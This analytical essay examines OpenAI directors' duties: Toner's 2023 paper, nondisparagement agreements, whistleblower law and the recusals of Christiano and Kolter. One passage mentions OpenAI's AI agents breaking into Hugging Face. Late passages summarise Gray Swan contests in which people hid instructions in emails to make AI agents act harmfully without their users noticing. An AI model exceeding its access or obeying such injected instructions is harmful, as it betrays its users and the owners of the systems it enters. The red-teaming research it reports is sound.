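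In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said that the press had overplayed the paper. The problem, she said, was not its substance but that, after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By then, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about whether to dismiss him.

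The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit heard more about this in May 2026. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reports that video testimony about Altman's honesty from two former directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, dominated the hearing on May 7. According to Field and Lopatto, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the jury heard that Altman had told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, that another director thought Toner should resign. That director denied ever saying so.

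Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* excerpts a 2025 deposition in which a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's "misrepresentation" that she had said Toner "should obviously leave the board" was one of the incidents that led to his dismissal, and she answered yes.

McCauley is a good witness to what she herself did or didn't say, but a weaker one to what Altman told Sutskever, which she didn't hear directly. She and Toner had also both lost their seats in the dispute, so neither was neutral. But Sutskever's testimony makes it harder to dismiss the story as a misunderstanding with no basis. He said that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and had supported the idea at least at one point. Although he soon voted to dismiss Altman, he shared Altman's low opinion of the paper and thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish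 it.

The paper played a small part in the dismissal. McCauley confirmed six incidents, and only the alleged false report about McCauley was related to the paper. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", rather than any single act, led to the decision (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*), so his doubts began long before the paper came out.

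Altman was entitled to argue that Toner should leave the board. OpenAI's directors could vote a colleague out, as four of them did to him that November. But a chief executive has no authority to discipline a director, so his reprimand had no legal force. If McCauley's account is accurate, Altman also misled one director about another's opinion on who should govern OpenAI, which raises a more serious question about loyalty than anything in the paper does.

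### Whether the paper broke a duty

The charge of breaching confidentiality is the easiest to answer, because everything the paper described about OpenAI had already happened in public or appeared in the press. By Toner's account, the board did not know about the plan to launch ChatGPT, so she could hardly have leaked it. She testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. The authors were openly guessing when they wrote that OpenAI had "presumably" not published detailed safety tests for ChatGPT because the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already in wide use. A director could have asked the company why and put the answer in the paper, but the text reads as if nobody had asked.

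Toner was privately critical of OpenAI's safety work. In her deposition she said the methods of the company's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. What she learned as a director may have made her more willing to put her name to a paper that criticised OpenAI, but readers could check the paper's argument without her inside knowledge.

Whether she disloyally harmed OpenAI is a closer question. Altman's best argument concerns the FTC investigation. A regulator who reads that one of OpenAI's own directors doubts its signals about safety might well press harder, and a lawyer opposing OpenAI could quote her. The paper's remark about copyright even touched on what the FTC was investigating, if the Times described the investigation correctly. Toner could have foreseen all this.

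A court would probably have found no breach by Toner. The FTC could already read the complaints her paper listed, and the paper gave it no new evidence. Under the approach Noble took in the Shocking Technologies case, foreseeable harm does not by itself make criticism disloyal. Simon Michael, the director in that case, told a company negotiating against his own that his company had no other investors. Toner published an argument for policymakers and did not urge anyone to punish OpenAI. Any loss would have been a side effect, and in his email, as the Times reported it, Altman mentioned a danger but no actual loss.

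A private motive would have weakened Toner's position. OpenAI's lawyer seemed to be looking for one when she questioned Sutskever, pointing out that Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. After dismissing Altman, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Toner testified that she thought the option "worth considering".

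This falls well short of showing that she wrote the paper to help Anthropic. The merger talks came later, in an emergency, and a former employer's connection to a competitor's founder is remote. The board had also discussed what counted as an unacceptable conflict, which by Toner's account was close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Praising such a company in a research paper isn't close involvement with it. She had an ordinary academic's interest in publishing, but OpenAI knew about that when it appointed her. Its 2021 announcement of her appointment cited a paper she had co-written for CSET on testing AI models.

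Toner's strongest argument rests on OpenAI's mission. According to the Times, OpenAI's website said in 2023 that each director's duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". A paper that helps governments distinguish sincere safety commitments from empty ones plausibly benefits humanity. The paper also held OpenAI to its own standard, since the company had warned about a race to the bottom. A 2023 study of how AI companies signal caution could not sensibly leave out the company behind ChatGPT. The research would have been worse, and readers would not have known why OpenAI was missing.

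Altman could answer that the mission needed a strong OpenAI. If OpenAI was more careful than most of its competitors, damaging governments' trust in it would give less careful companies more influence. This worry is reasonable, and the law lets directors consider it, but it depends on OpenAI really being more careful, which the paper had questioned. A director who accepted Altman's argument without checking that assumption could never criticise the company in public, however badly it behaved. Toner was entitled to weigh the matter differently, so long as she did so honestly and used only information that was already public.

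### Notice, timing and manners

None of the duties described so far requires a director to show the board her research before publishing it. A contract or board policy can require this, and if OpenAI had such a rule in 2023, a judge would probably have taken it seriously. The Times' account of Altman's email does not mention one. Without such a rule, Toner would have had no duty to give the board advance notice, though doing so would have been prudent.

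Advance notice would have been prudent because it takes little effort. Suppose a director sends her colleagues a copy three days before publication and tells them that she will correct errors of fact but will not change her conclusions. The press office can prepare an answer, the lawyers can tell the FTC about the paper before a journalist does, and the other directors do not have to learn about it from an angry chief executive. Notice could turn into a request for approval, which would let the company edit research about itself, but three days leaves little time for that.

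Toner might have done better to delay the paper, because the investigation made it a bad time to criticise OpenAI and waiting a few months would have done little harm to a general paper about signalling. Alternatively, she could have left the company case study to Imbrie and Daniels and taken her name off it, though readers might then not have realised that an OpenAI director had helped with the rest.

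Toner also risked a board seat that may have mattered more than the passage. Heath reports that in 2023 the directors were considering several AI safety experts for the board, including Paul Christiano, and Toner testified that Altman's conduct had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding one. If the board had removed her over the paper, OpenAI would have lost a director who wanted more safety expertise, for the sake of a few paragraphs in a think-tank report that few people outside policy circles were likely to read. She could have known that the board was divided, though not how the year would end.

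Some of the remaining objections are about manners. Colleagues who have spent years building something may feel betrayed when a director praises their closest competitor in print, and it would have been considerate to tell them in person. Sutskever's reaction seems to be of this kind. He called the article "strange", but said he did not recall the nature of its criticism, only that it praised Anthropic. Bad manners are not a breach of fiduciary duty, though they can have serious consequences because people who work together on a board need to trust one another.

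A defender of Altman might say, with some justice, that this division is too neat, because a director who ignores prudence often enough is failing to take care. A director who published an attack on her company every month, each time during a delicate negotiation, would be more than tactless, and a court might eventually call her conduct disloyal, but one moderate paper is nowhere near that point.

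### Changing the facts

Suppose a director of an ordinary for-profit AI company had published the same paper. Confidentiality would be no more of a problem than it was for Toner, since the facts were public. But the director could not say that her duty was to humanity. She would have to argue that honest criticism benefits the company in the long run, perhaps because regulators trust a company whose directors speak frankly. Praise for a competitor would also look worse, since customers who switched to Claude would take money from the stockholders she is supposed to serve. She would probably still win in court, because the paper criticises the company but does not sabotage it. Her case would be weaker, though, and stockholders could vote her out without proving that she had done anything wrong. A director of a public benefit corporation would be somewhere in between, because she could appeal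 to its stated public benefit but would also have to consider investors.

Suppose that Toner had used board papers in *Decoding Intentions*. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without review by the joint safety board, which vetted releases, and that Altman had failed to disclose this. The episode would have been better evidence of how OpenAI's safeguards worked in practice than anything in the paper. Unlike a system card, which shows policymakers how a company wants to be seen, a missed review shows whether its safeguards hold when nobody outside is watching. If Toner had known about the test that October and included it, the paper would have been more useful to its readers but very probably a breach of her duty. OpenAI's mission would have given her a reason to disclose the test but not the authority, because only the board could release the information.

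If the paper had praised OpenAI and criticised Anthropic, Altman probably would not have reprimanded Toner. Yet an objection to directors using their position to sway the public would apply equally to praise, which also influences readers, at least those who do not know about her board seat. Altman minded the harm to OpenAI, which is understandable in a chief executive but, on Noble's reasoning, not enough to make a director disloyal.

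Praise for OpenAI would have been a bigger problem for CSET than criticism. Readers who later learned that Toner sat on the company's board would have had good reason to distrust the paper, and perhaps the centre's other work. Disclosing a board seat matters most when a director's research favours her company, which is also when the company has least reason to complain.

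## Nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms, and what the law lets a director report

Helen Toner's 2023 paper probably broke none of her duties as a director. But if she had promised in writing never to disparage OpenAI, the paper might well have breached that promise by comparing the company unfavourably with Anthropic, even though the facts in the paper were already public.

### What a contract adds to a director's duties

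A director owes fiduciary duties whether or not she signs anything, and if a dispute reaches court, a judge decides what those duties required. A contract binds her only if she agrees to it, but it can forbid things that no judge would call disloyal. To show a breach of contract, the company needs to prove only that she did what she had promised not to do.

A contract can also outlast a director's duty of loyalty, which largely ends when she leaves the board, although she still may not misuse what she learned in confidence. In a contract, she can agree never to criticise the company. The contract can also specify what she will forfeit if she breaks it, and require any dispute to go to a private arbitrator instead of a public court.

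A nondisclosure term forbids a director to reveal specified information, even if it makes the company look good. A nondisparagement term forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing secret. Suppose a company has published some weak safety tests, and its next model has done very well on a test that no outsider knows about. A former director who has signed only a nondisclosure term may say on television that the published tests are weak, but she may not mention the new result. A nondisparagement term would stop her from criticising the published tests but not from praising the secret result, which her duty of confidentiality would still forbid.

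A nondisclosure term mostly repeats a director's duty of confidentiality, though it may help clarify what is confidential. A nondisparagement term restricts her more, because it can bar criticism based on public facts, which is most of what her other duties leave her free to say.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms for years before the public found out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that former employees had agreed never to criticise the company. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a passage in which she wrote that even admitting the agreement existed violated it.

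A copy of the agreement from that year is now public. In it, OpenAI (2024) required a departing employee to:

- keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close relative
- keep OpenAI's confidential information secret with no time limit, including its staffing, practices and "philosophies"
- make no disparaging or derogatory statement to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation"
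- avoid interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors
- pay for any damage a breach caused, and give back the equity received under the agreement.

The nondisparagement term had no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's directors and equity holders, so a former engineer who signed it could not safely say in public that the board was failing to supervise Sam Altman.

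In return, employees kept their vested equity, which they had already earned. OpenAI told them in a covering letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep it, and Piper found a case in which the company set a seven-day deadline. Hetzner reports that Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

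Altman wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the threat to do so and said he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox a few days later showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such provisions. The signatures make his denial harder to believe, though they do not prove that he knew, because executives sign many papers.

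On May 23, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop nondisparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Under a mutual term, the company also promises not to disparage the person leaving. Senior people who leave after a quarrel are probably the most likely to negotiate one, so the release may have excluded some of the former employees with the most criticism to make.

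It was also hard to tell whom OpenAI had released. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and only five had publicly reported being free of it. One former employee wrote beneath the post that OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so this person had to ask the company for permission to say that the agreement had existed.

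The nondisparagement term may have silenced people less than its wording suggests. Beth Barnes, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had signed the agreement and assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She wrote in her comment on the post that she thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism of AI companies. She also mentioned the companies' informal power, such as being able to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. A company can use that power against a director too, even after it removes the nondisparagement term from its contracts.

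### Paul Christiano's agreement

The people named in the forum post included Paul Christiano, who by then was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The post said it was unclear whether he had signed, and argued that the public could hardly trust someone to evaluate an AI company while he was legally obliged not to criticise it.

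In September 2026, after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, a reader asked him online whether he had signed a nondisparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI in 2021. He replied that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed the matter publicly, and that he disagreed with critics' legal and practical analysis of the agreement. He said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none.

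He had no equity that OpenAI could have threatened to take away while he was a federal official, though in principle he could still have been liable for damages. The agreement let signers give information to government agencies, so it should not have stopped him from reporting a dangerous model to his own employer. But on its face it could have discouraged him from criticising OpenAI in public.

Hilton doubted that this made much practical difference. In a reply to the post, he pointed out that officials who evaluate AI companies already avoid disparaging them, so as not to look partisan. This is a good answer to the charge that the agreement changed what Christiano said, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. It answers the complaint about secrecy less well, because people who read Christiano's bland remarks about OpenAI, or noticed that he made none, could not take into account a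 promise they had never heard of. Hilton accepted that the agreements did more damage the more prominent the signer was.

One reader in 2026 worried instead about whether Christiano, having kept quiet about the agreement for so long, would speak up if he saw something alarming as a director. His silence before May 2024 shows little, because he had promised to keep the agreement secret. After OpenAI's public retreat he had less reason to stay quiet, but he still said nothing until someone asked. That is some evidence that he doesn't volunteer awkward facts about his ties to the company, but only weak evidence about what he would do in an emergency, when far more would depend on his speaking. The reader found his explanation fairly reasonable.

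### What OpenAI's directors sign

Very little is publicly known about the terms OpenAI's directors agree to. The company does not appear to have published their contracts or the confidentiality policy that covers directors.

According to the forum post, former director Holden Karnofsky confirmed that he had not signed the exit agreement. The post does not establish whether Toner signed one, but says she might be bound if OpenAI had expected directors to sign something similar. She has since publicly accused Altman of lying to the board, and wrote with Tasha McCauley in *The Economist* that AI companies' self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Such statements would be very risky under a lifelong ban on criticism, so she probably isn't bound by one.

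None of this shows what Zico Kolter or Christiano signed when they joined. When Kolter declined to discuss his committee's interventions in 2025, he may have been obeying a contract, a board policy or only the ordinary duty of confidentiality. The public cannot tell which. This matters because a director who has signed no nondisparagement term is free to criticise OpenAI based on public facts, so that director's silence may mean only that they have no criticism to make.

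Either of them could clear this up by stating that he is under no agreement that restricts criticism of OpenAI, as the forum post proposed that former employees do. The more people make such a statement, the more readers will notice who has not. A director bound by a secret term could say nothing, and so avoid both lying and breaking the term. But a company could defeat the scheme by requiring everyone to keep quiet about whether they had signed.

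### The terms Dean Ball published

An employee has already gone further than this. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House official, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy. When he announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) set out what he would still be free to write.

Nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He said he would not have taken the job otherwise. But he thought the law might stop him from commenting on lawsuits involving OpenAI, especially if he had non-public information about them, and he would not discuss future products or other confidential plans. He also expected to adjust his tone to the new role, but said he would decide how.

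A director could also be free to publish without the company's approval. She needs that freedom more than Ball does, because he works for OpenAI's managers, while a director supervises them. If the managers could edit her articles, they would control what their supervisor told the public. The duty of loyalty doesn't require her to submit her writing to anyone, so the company would give up little by promising not to ask her to.

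Her contract could also give her the right to disagree with the company's leaders. Judge Noble's reasoning in the Shocking Technologies case already gives directors considerable freedom to do this, but with a contract she would not have to rely on an opinion that the court later vacated. The contract could not release her entirely from her duty of loyalty, so a clause about intellectual independence would be a poor defence if she used her column to help a competitor take the company's customers.

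Ball's exceptions would restrict a director much more than they restrict him. Ball may know about a few lawsuits and some future products, but a member of the Safety and Security Committee hears about the safety of every major model before its release. An exception for confidential plans therefore covers most of what makes a member's opinion worth hearing. The same terms could let Ball write about nearly everything he cares about but limit Kolter to little beyond what OpenAI has published.

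A company can promise not to edit someone's writing without promising to keep them on. Ball did not say that OpenAI had agreed not to dismiss him over something he wrote. A director would have a similar problem, because the company can honour her contract and still choose someone else when her term ends.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Some reports remain lawful however strict a contract is. OpenAI's exit agreement acknowledged that signers could still give information to state and federal agencies and comply with court orders. Legislators have also protected people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but most of these protections were written for employees.

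| Law | Whom it protects | Protected reports | Statements to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual, including a director | To the SEC, about possible breaches of securities law | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | To the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Not covered |
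| New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, § 715-b | Directors, officers, employees and volunteers of larger nonprofits | Through the procedures in the nonprofit's own policy | Not mentioned |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers and board members, including non-executive ones | Inside the organisation or to an authority, about breaches of certain EU laws | Covered in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees, and contractors in a later version | Inside the company or to government | Not covered |

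SEC Rule 21F-17 is the most useful of these to an American director. Nobody may impede an individual from telling the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, and the rule specifically forbids threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It also lets the staff talk to a director who has contacted them without asking the company's lawyers. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements in which employees gave up any reward for reporting to the agency. (OpenAI's 2024 agreement asked employees to waive money from some claims that an agency pursued on their behalf, which is a similar idea, though not obviously the same thing.)

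But the rule concerns securities law, which a company does not necessarily break by selling a dangerous product. Suppose a director learns that a model has failed a safety test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. She can report a possible fraud to the SEC if the company has told investors that the model passed, but if it has told them nothing misleading, the rule may not cover her report. Federal law also forbids employers to punish people who report to the SEC, but that protection covers employment, so it would be little help to an outside director who lost her seat.

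California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from using a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53's rules, such as those on publishing its approach to safety.

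An outside director is ordinarily not an employee, so SB 53 does not protect her. The law requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director may therefore learn of a danger from a protected engineer but have no such protection herself if she passes the warning on.

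New York's rule does cover directors. It requires nonprofits with at least 20 employees and more than $1 million in annual revenue to adopt a policy protecting directors from retaliation if they report in good faith that someone in the organisation has done something illegal, fraudulent or against its adopted policies. Including adopted policies would help a director worried about AI, because a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the rule probably does not apply to it. The rule also does not expressly give directors a right to sue over retaliation.

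The EU's directive is broader. Article 4 covers members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, "including non-executive members". They may report to an authority without reporting internally first, and they cannot waive this protection. The directive also protects a director who speaks publicly, including to the press, if she has told an authority and it has not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules.

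An American director should not rely on the directive, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, and a Delaware judge deciding whether she had been disloyal to a Delaware corporation would probably apply Delaware law. It would be more useful to a director of a European developer. It shows that a law can protect non-executive directors, and some of their public statements, without letting directors publish whatever they like.

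Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging legislators to improve the proposals. Prospects for AI legislation then got worse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

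Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. That would be a big improvement for safety researchers, because much of what they worry about is legal. But the bill covers employees, and the amendment adds contractors. An outside director is usually neither, so the bill might give no added protection to a professor on an AI company's board.

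This gap is less serious than it looks, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people's jobs, and a professor's job is at her university. As a director, she risks a lawsuit and the loss of her board seat. If she privately told an authority about a real danger, the company would look very bad suing her, and a judge would probably be reluctant to call the report disloyal. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit can go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Federal law also protects her from trade secret liability if she tells an official in confidence about a suspected violation of the law.

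A director has much less protection if she tells a newspaper than if she tells an official. This is sensible, because an official can check whether her warning is right, order the company to act and keep the details from its competitors, while a newspaper can only publish the warning. But an official may lack the expertise or the will to act. The European directive allows for this by protecting some people who go to the press after an authority has failed to act. None of the American measures in the table does, so a director whose warning an agency ignores may have no protected way to tell the public.

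### Three dismissals over sensitive information

It is not always obvious who counts as an outsider. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied punishing them for raising safety concerns, but gave few details.

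The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak did his best to follow them. Korbak separately said in public that OpenAI had given his communication with METR as the reason for dismissing him, even though "talking to METR" was his job.

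Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Also according to the letter, Wang opened a sensitive email by accident because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes.

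The letter is more detailed than OpenAI's statement, but the people who wrote it chose which details to include. An employer may have legal reasons to say little about people it has dismissed. Both accounts could be partly true. A policy can clearly forbid staff to share sensitive information and still leave them unsure what counts as sensitive when investigators from METR ask an unexpected question. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive, but less than his superiors would have.

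Whistleblower law would have been of little use to the researchers. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it something does not count as telling an attorney general or a federal agency, and SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report. The researchers also thought they were doing their jobs, and did not describe their outside work as whistleblowing.

An academic director could get into the same kind of trouble more easily. She probably knows people at METR and at rival companies, and may have taught some of them. If she asks one of them whether a worrying test result is plausible, she may think she is checking the facts before a vote, as her duty of care encourages, while the company may consider it a leak. She has no manager to consult, and her job description is unlikely to mention METR.

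The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A director should ask for the same before she needs it, preferably as a board resolution that states which organisations she may consult and what she may show them. An informal understanding might not be enough, since OpenAI dismissed Balesni even though he believed that senior people there supported his work.

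## Recusal from board decisions and from related research

A director can have a conflict of interest even if she keeps the company's information confidential and has signed no restrictive contract. The usual remedy is recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision or a piece of research because of a conflicting interest or duty. A researcher on an AI company's board may have to recuse herself from board decisions, from research and, if she also works for the government, from government work.

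A director's outside interest could distort the board's decisions. Two of OpenAI's directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks that are OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the banks are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a model for more tests, and Vélez's bank is waiting for that model. He would have a reason to vote against the delay that is unrelated to OpenAI's interests or its mission. He could tell the other directors this and leave before the vote. They should want him to, because the business judgment rule protects a decision only if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it.

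In research, the bias comes from the board seat. A professor who owes an AI company loyalty might, perhaps without noticing, choose tests that its models are likely to pass. The company has little reason to object, so her university or co-authors have to ask her to step aside from the research. If a director also holds public office, the board seat might bias a decision that affects everyone, such as whether a model is too good at helping people attack power stations.

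Recusal in one role does not address conflicts of interest in another. A professor who leaves the room whenever the board discusses her start-up does not make her papers about the company's models any more reliable.

### Disclosure, divestment and management plans

People often talk about recusal and disclosure as if they were much the same, but they solve different problems.

| Remedy | What the director does | What it cures | What remains |
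|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells people about the interest | Their ignorance of it | The bias, if there is one |
| Recusal | Takes no part in the decision or study | Her direct influence | Her colleagues' wish to please her, and the loss of her expertise |
| Divestment | Gives up her shares | Her financial motive | Her duties as a director, and her loyalty to friends |
| Management plan | Follows written conditions from her university | Whatever the conditions cover | Whatever they leave out |

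Divestment works best when the only conflict is financial. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan with Zico Kolter and others, chose to divest from it in 2024. Selling shares doesn't end a director's duty of loyalty. Paul Christiano has no OpenAI equity, but he will owe duties to the OpenAI Foundation until he leaves its board.

A management plan lets a researcher with a conflict of interest continue her work under supervision. It might require a colleague to check her data, forbid her to assign students to work that benefits the company, and require her to disclose the board seat in every paper. University rules on conflicts of interest tend to focus on money, so a plan could cover a professor's shares in detail but omit the duty she owes as a director. Universities also limit how much time professors spend on outside work, which protects students and colleagues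 from an absent professor but doesn't reduce bias in her research.

### Christiano's federal job

Christiano kept his post as a federal adviser when he joined the board, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Federal law generally forbids officials to take part in particular matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit, so he probably had to recuse himself from some matters.

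Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) gives a slightly different account. It reports that Christiano had already left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was advising another safety office in the Commerce Department, and that he would step aside from government work related to OpenAI, "including model evaluations". Under that wording, he might still be able to test models made by Anthropic or Google, which the Foundation's wording rules out.

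The wider recusal is better. If Christiano tested a rival's model and judged it dangerous, OpenAI might gain customers. He would also learn the rival's secrets while owing a duty to the charity that controls OpenAI. Even if he were fair, the rival would have good reason to tell the government less.

But the wider recusal deprives the government of most of the work it hired Paul Christiano to do. His staff page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, describes his original job as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, and giving guidance on how to conduct such tests. The government keeps the tests he has already designed and the staff he worked with, but loses his help when a result is ambiguous or a new model can do something that the old tests don't measure. Few people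 have designed such tests for a government, trained models at a leading company and founded an alignment research organisation, so his replacement is likely to be less experienced.

It is unclear which matters he may still advise on. Suppose the Commerce Department is considering a standard that would require six months of testing before any company, including OpenAI, releases a major model. If that counts as an OpenAI matter, he can advise on hardly anything important about advanced AI, but if it doesn't, an OpenAI director may help write the rules for OpenAI. The Foundation's one-sentence description doesn't settle this, and the department should say publicly whether his recusal covers such standards.

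Recusal also works only from the day it starts. Christiano may remember confidential results from earlier tests of other companies' models. He can refuse to repeat them at OpenAI, but they may still affect his judgement, as confidential information could affect any director's.

He dealt with an earlier conflict more simply, by leaving Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the government in 2024, according to Financial News. Anthropic lost his advice, but the government could use all of his expertise. In 2026 he kept both posts, so the government loses some of that expertise. The public may still benefit overall, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and he may do more good there. But the committee oversees only one company, while the government tests models from several.

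### Kolter's four roles

Kolter's roles overlap more. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a speaker biography for a technology conference, lists his posts at Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI, Gray Swan and Bosch. The Bosch post is the least worrying of these, though he should recuse himself if OpenAI's board ever discusses a contract with Bosch.

Gray Swan is a more difficult case because it makes money from the subject his committee oversees. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises security testing for businesses that use AI and for "the frontier labs building it". In August 2024, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Gray Swan now lists him as co-founder and chief scientist. The difference matters because a co-founder is more likely than an adviser to own a large share of a company.

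OpenAI has supported Gray Swan's work. In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the agents ran on 22 models and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. All three companies' models were among those tested. The paper's main text has no separate statement of the researchers' other interests. The contests have since become regular. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a later contest between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and names OpenAI as one of Gray Swan's partners.

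Suppose Kolter's committee is considering whether OpenAI should pay for more outside testing before it releases a model. Kolter's own company, Gray Swan, is an obvious candidate. If he stepped aside from the whole discussion, the committee would lose its leading expert on how people get past a model's safeguards. It would be better for him to help decide whether the model needs more testing and to leave before the others choose who will do it. This solution is imperfect, because a chair who often recommends outside testing increases demand for his company's services. But Gray Swan has competitors, and ordering slightly too many tests is less dangerous than not knowing which tests to order.

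According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware require it to have robust conflict of interest policies. But outsiders can't learn from that requirement, or from even a complete list of Kolter's jobs, whether he recuses himself when Gray Swan comes up. OpenAI could explain this in a paragraph without revealing anything about a model, and Carnegie Mellon could do the same for his research.

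Since joining the board, Kolter has co-written at least one paper that tests OpenAI's models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including GPT-5. The attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, to try to make the agent do something harmful without its user noticing. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models were among the more resistant.

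Kolter is one of the two senior authors, and the author list gives Gray Swan as his only affiliation. The list also includes three OpenAI employees, so readers can see that OpenAI took part, but not that Kolter helps govern it.

The design of the contest left fairly little room for favouritism. Gray Swan hid the models' names from the attackers and shuffled their order, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The UK and US government institutes received the full data. These precautions make the result more trustworthy than a sentence about Kolter's board seat would, but they don't cover every choice. The researchers designed the scenarios with OpenAI and other companies, and they switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer. Either choice could help one company more than another, even if nobody intended it to.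 A competitor of OpenAI's won, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show whether OpenAI would have scored worse in a different test.

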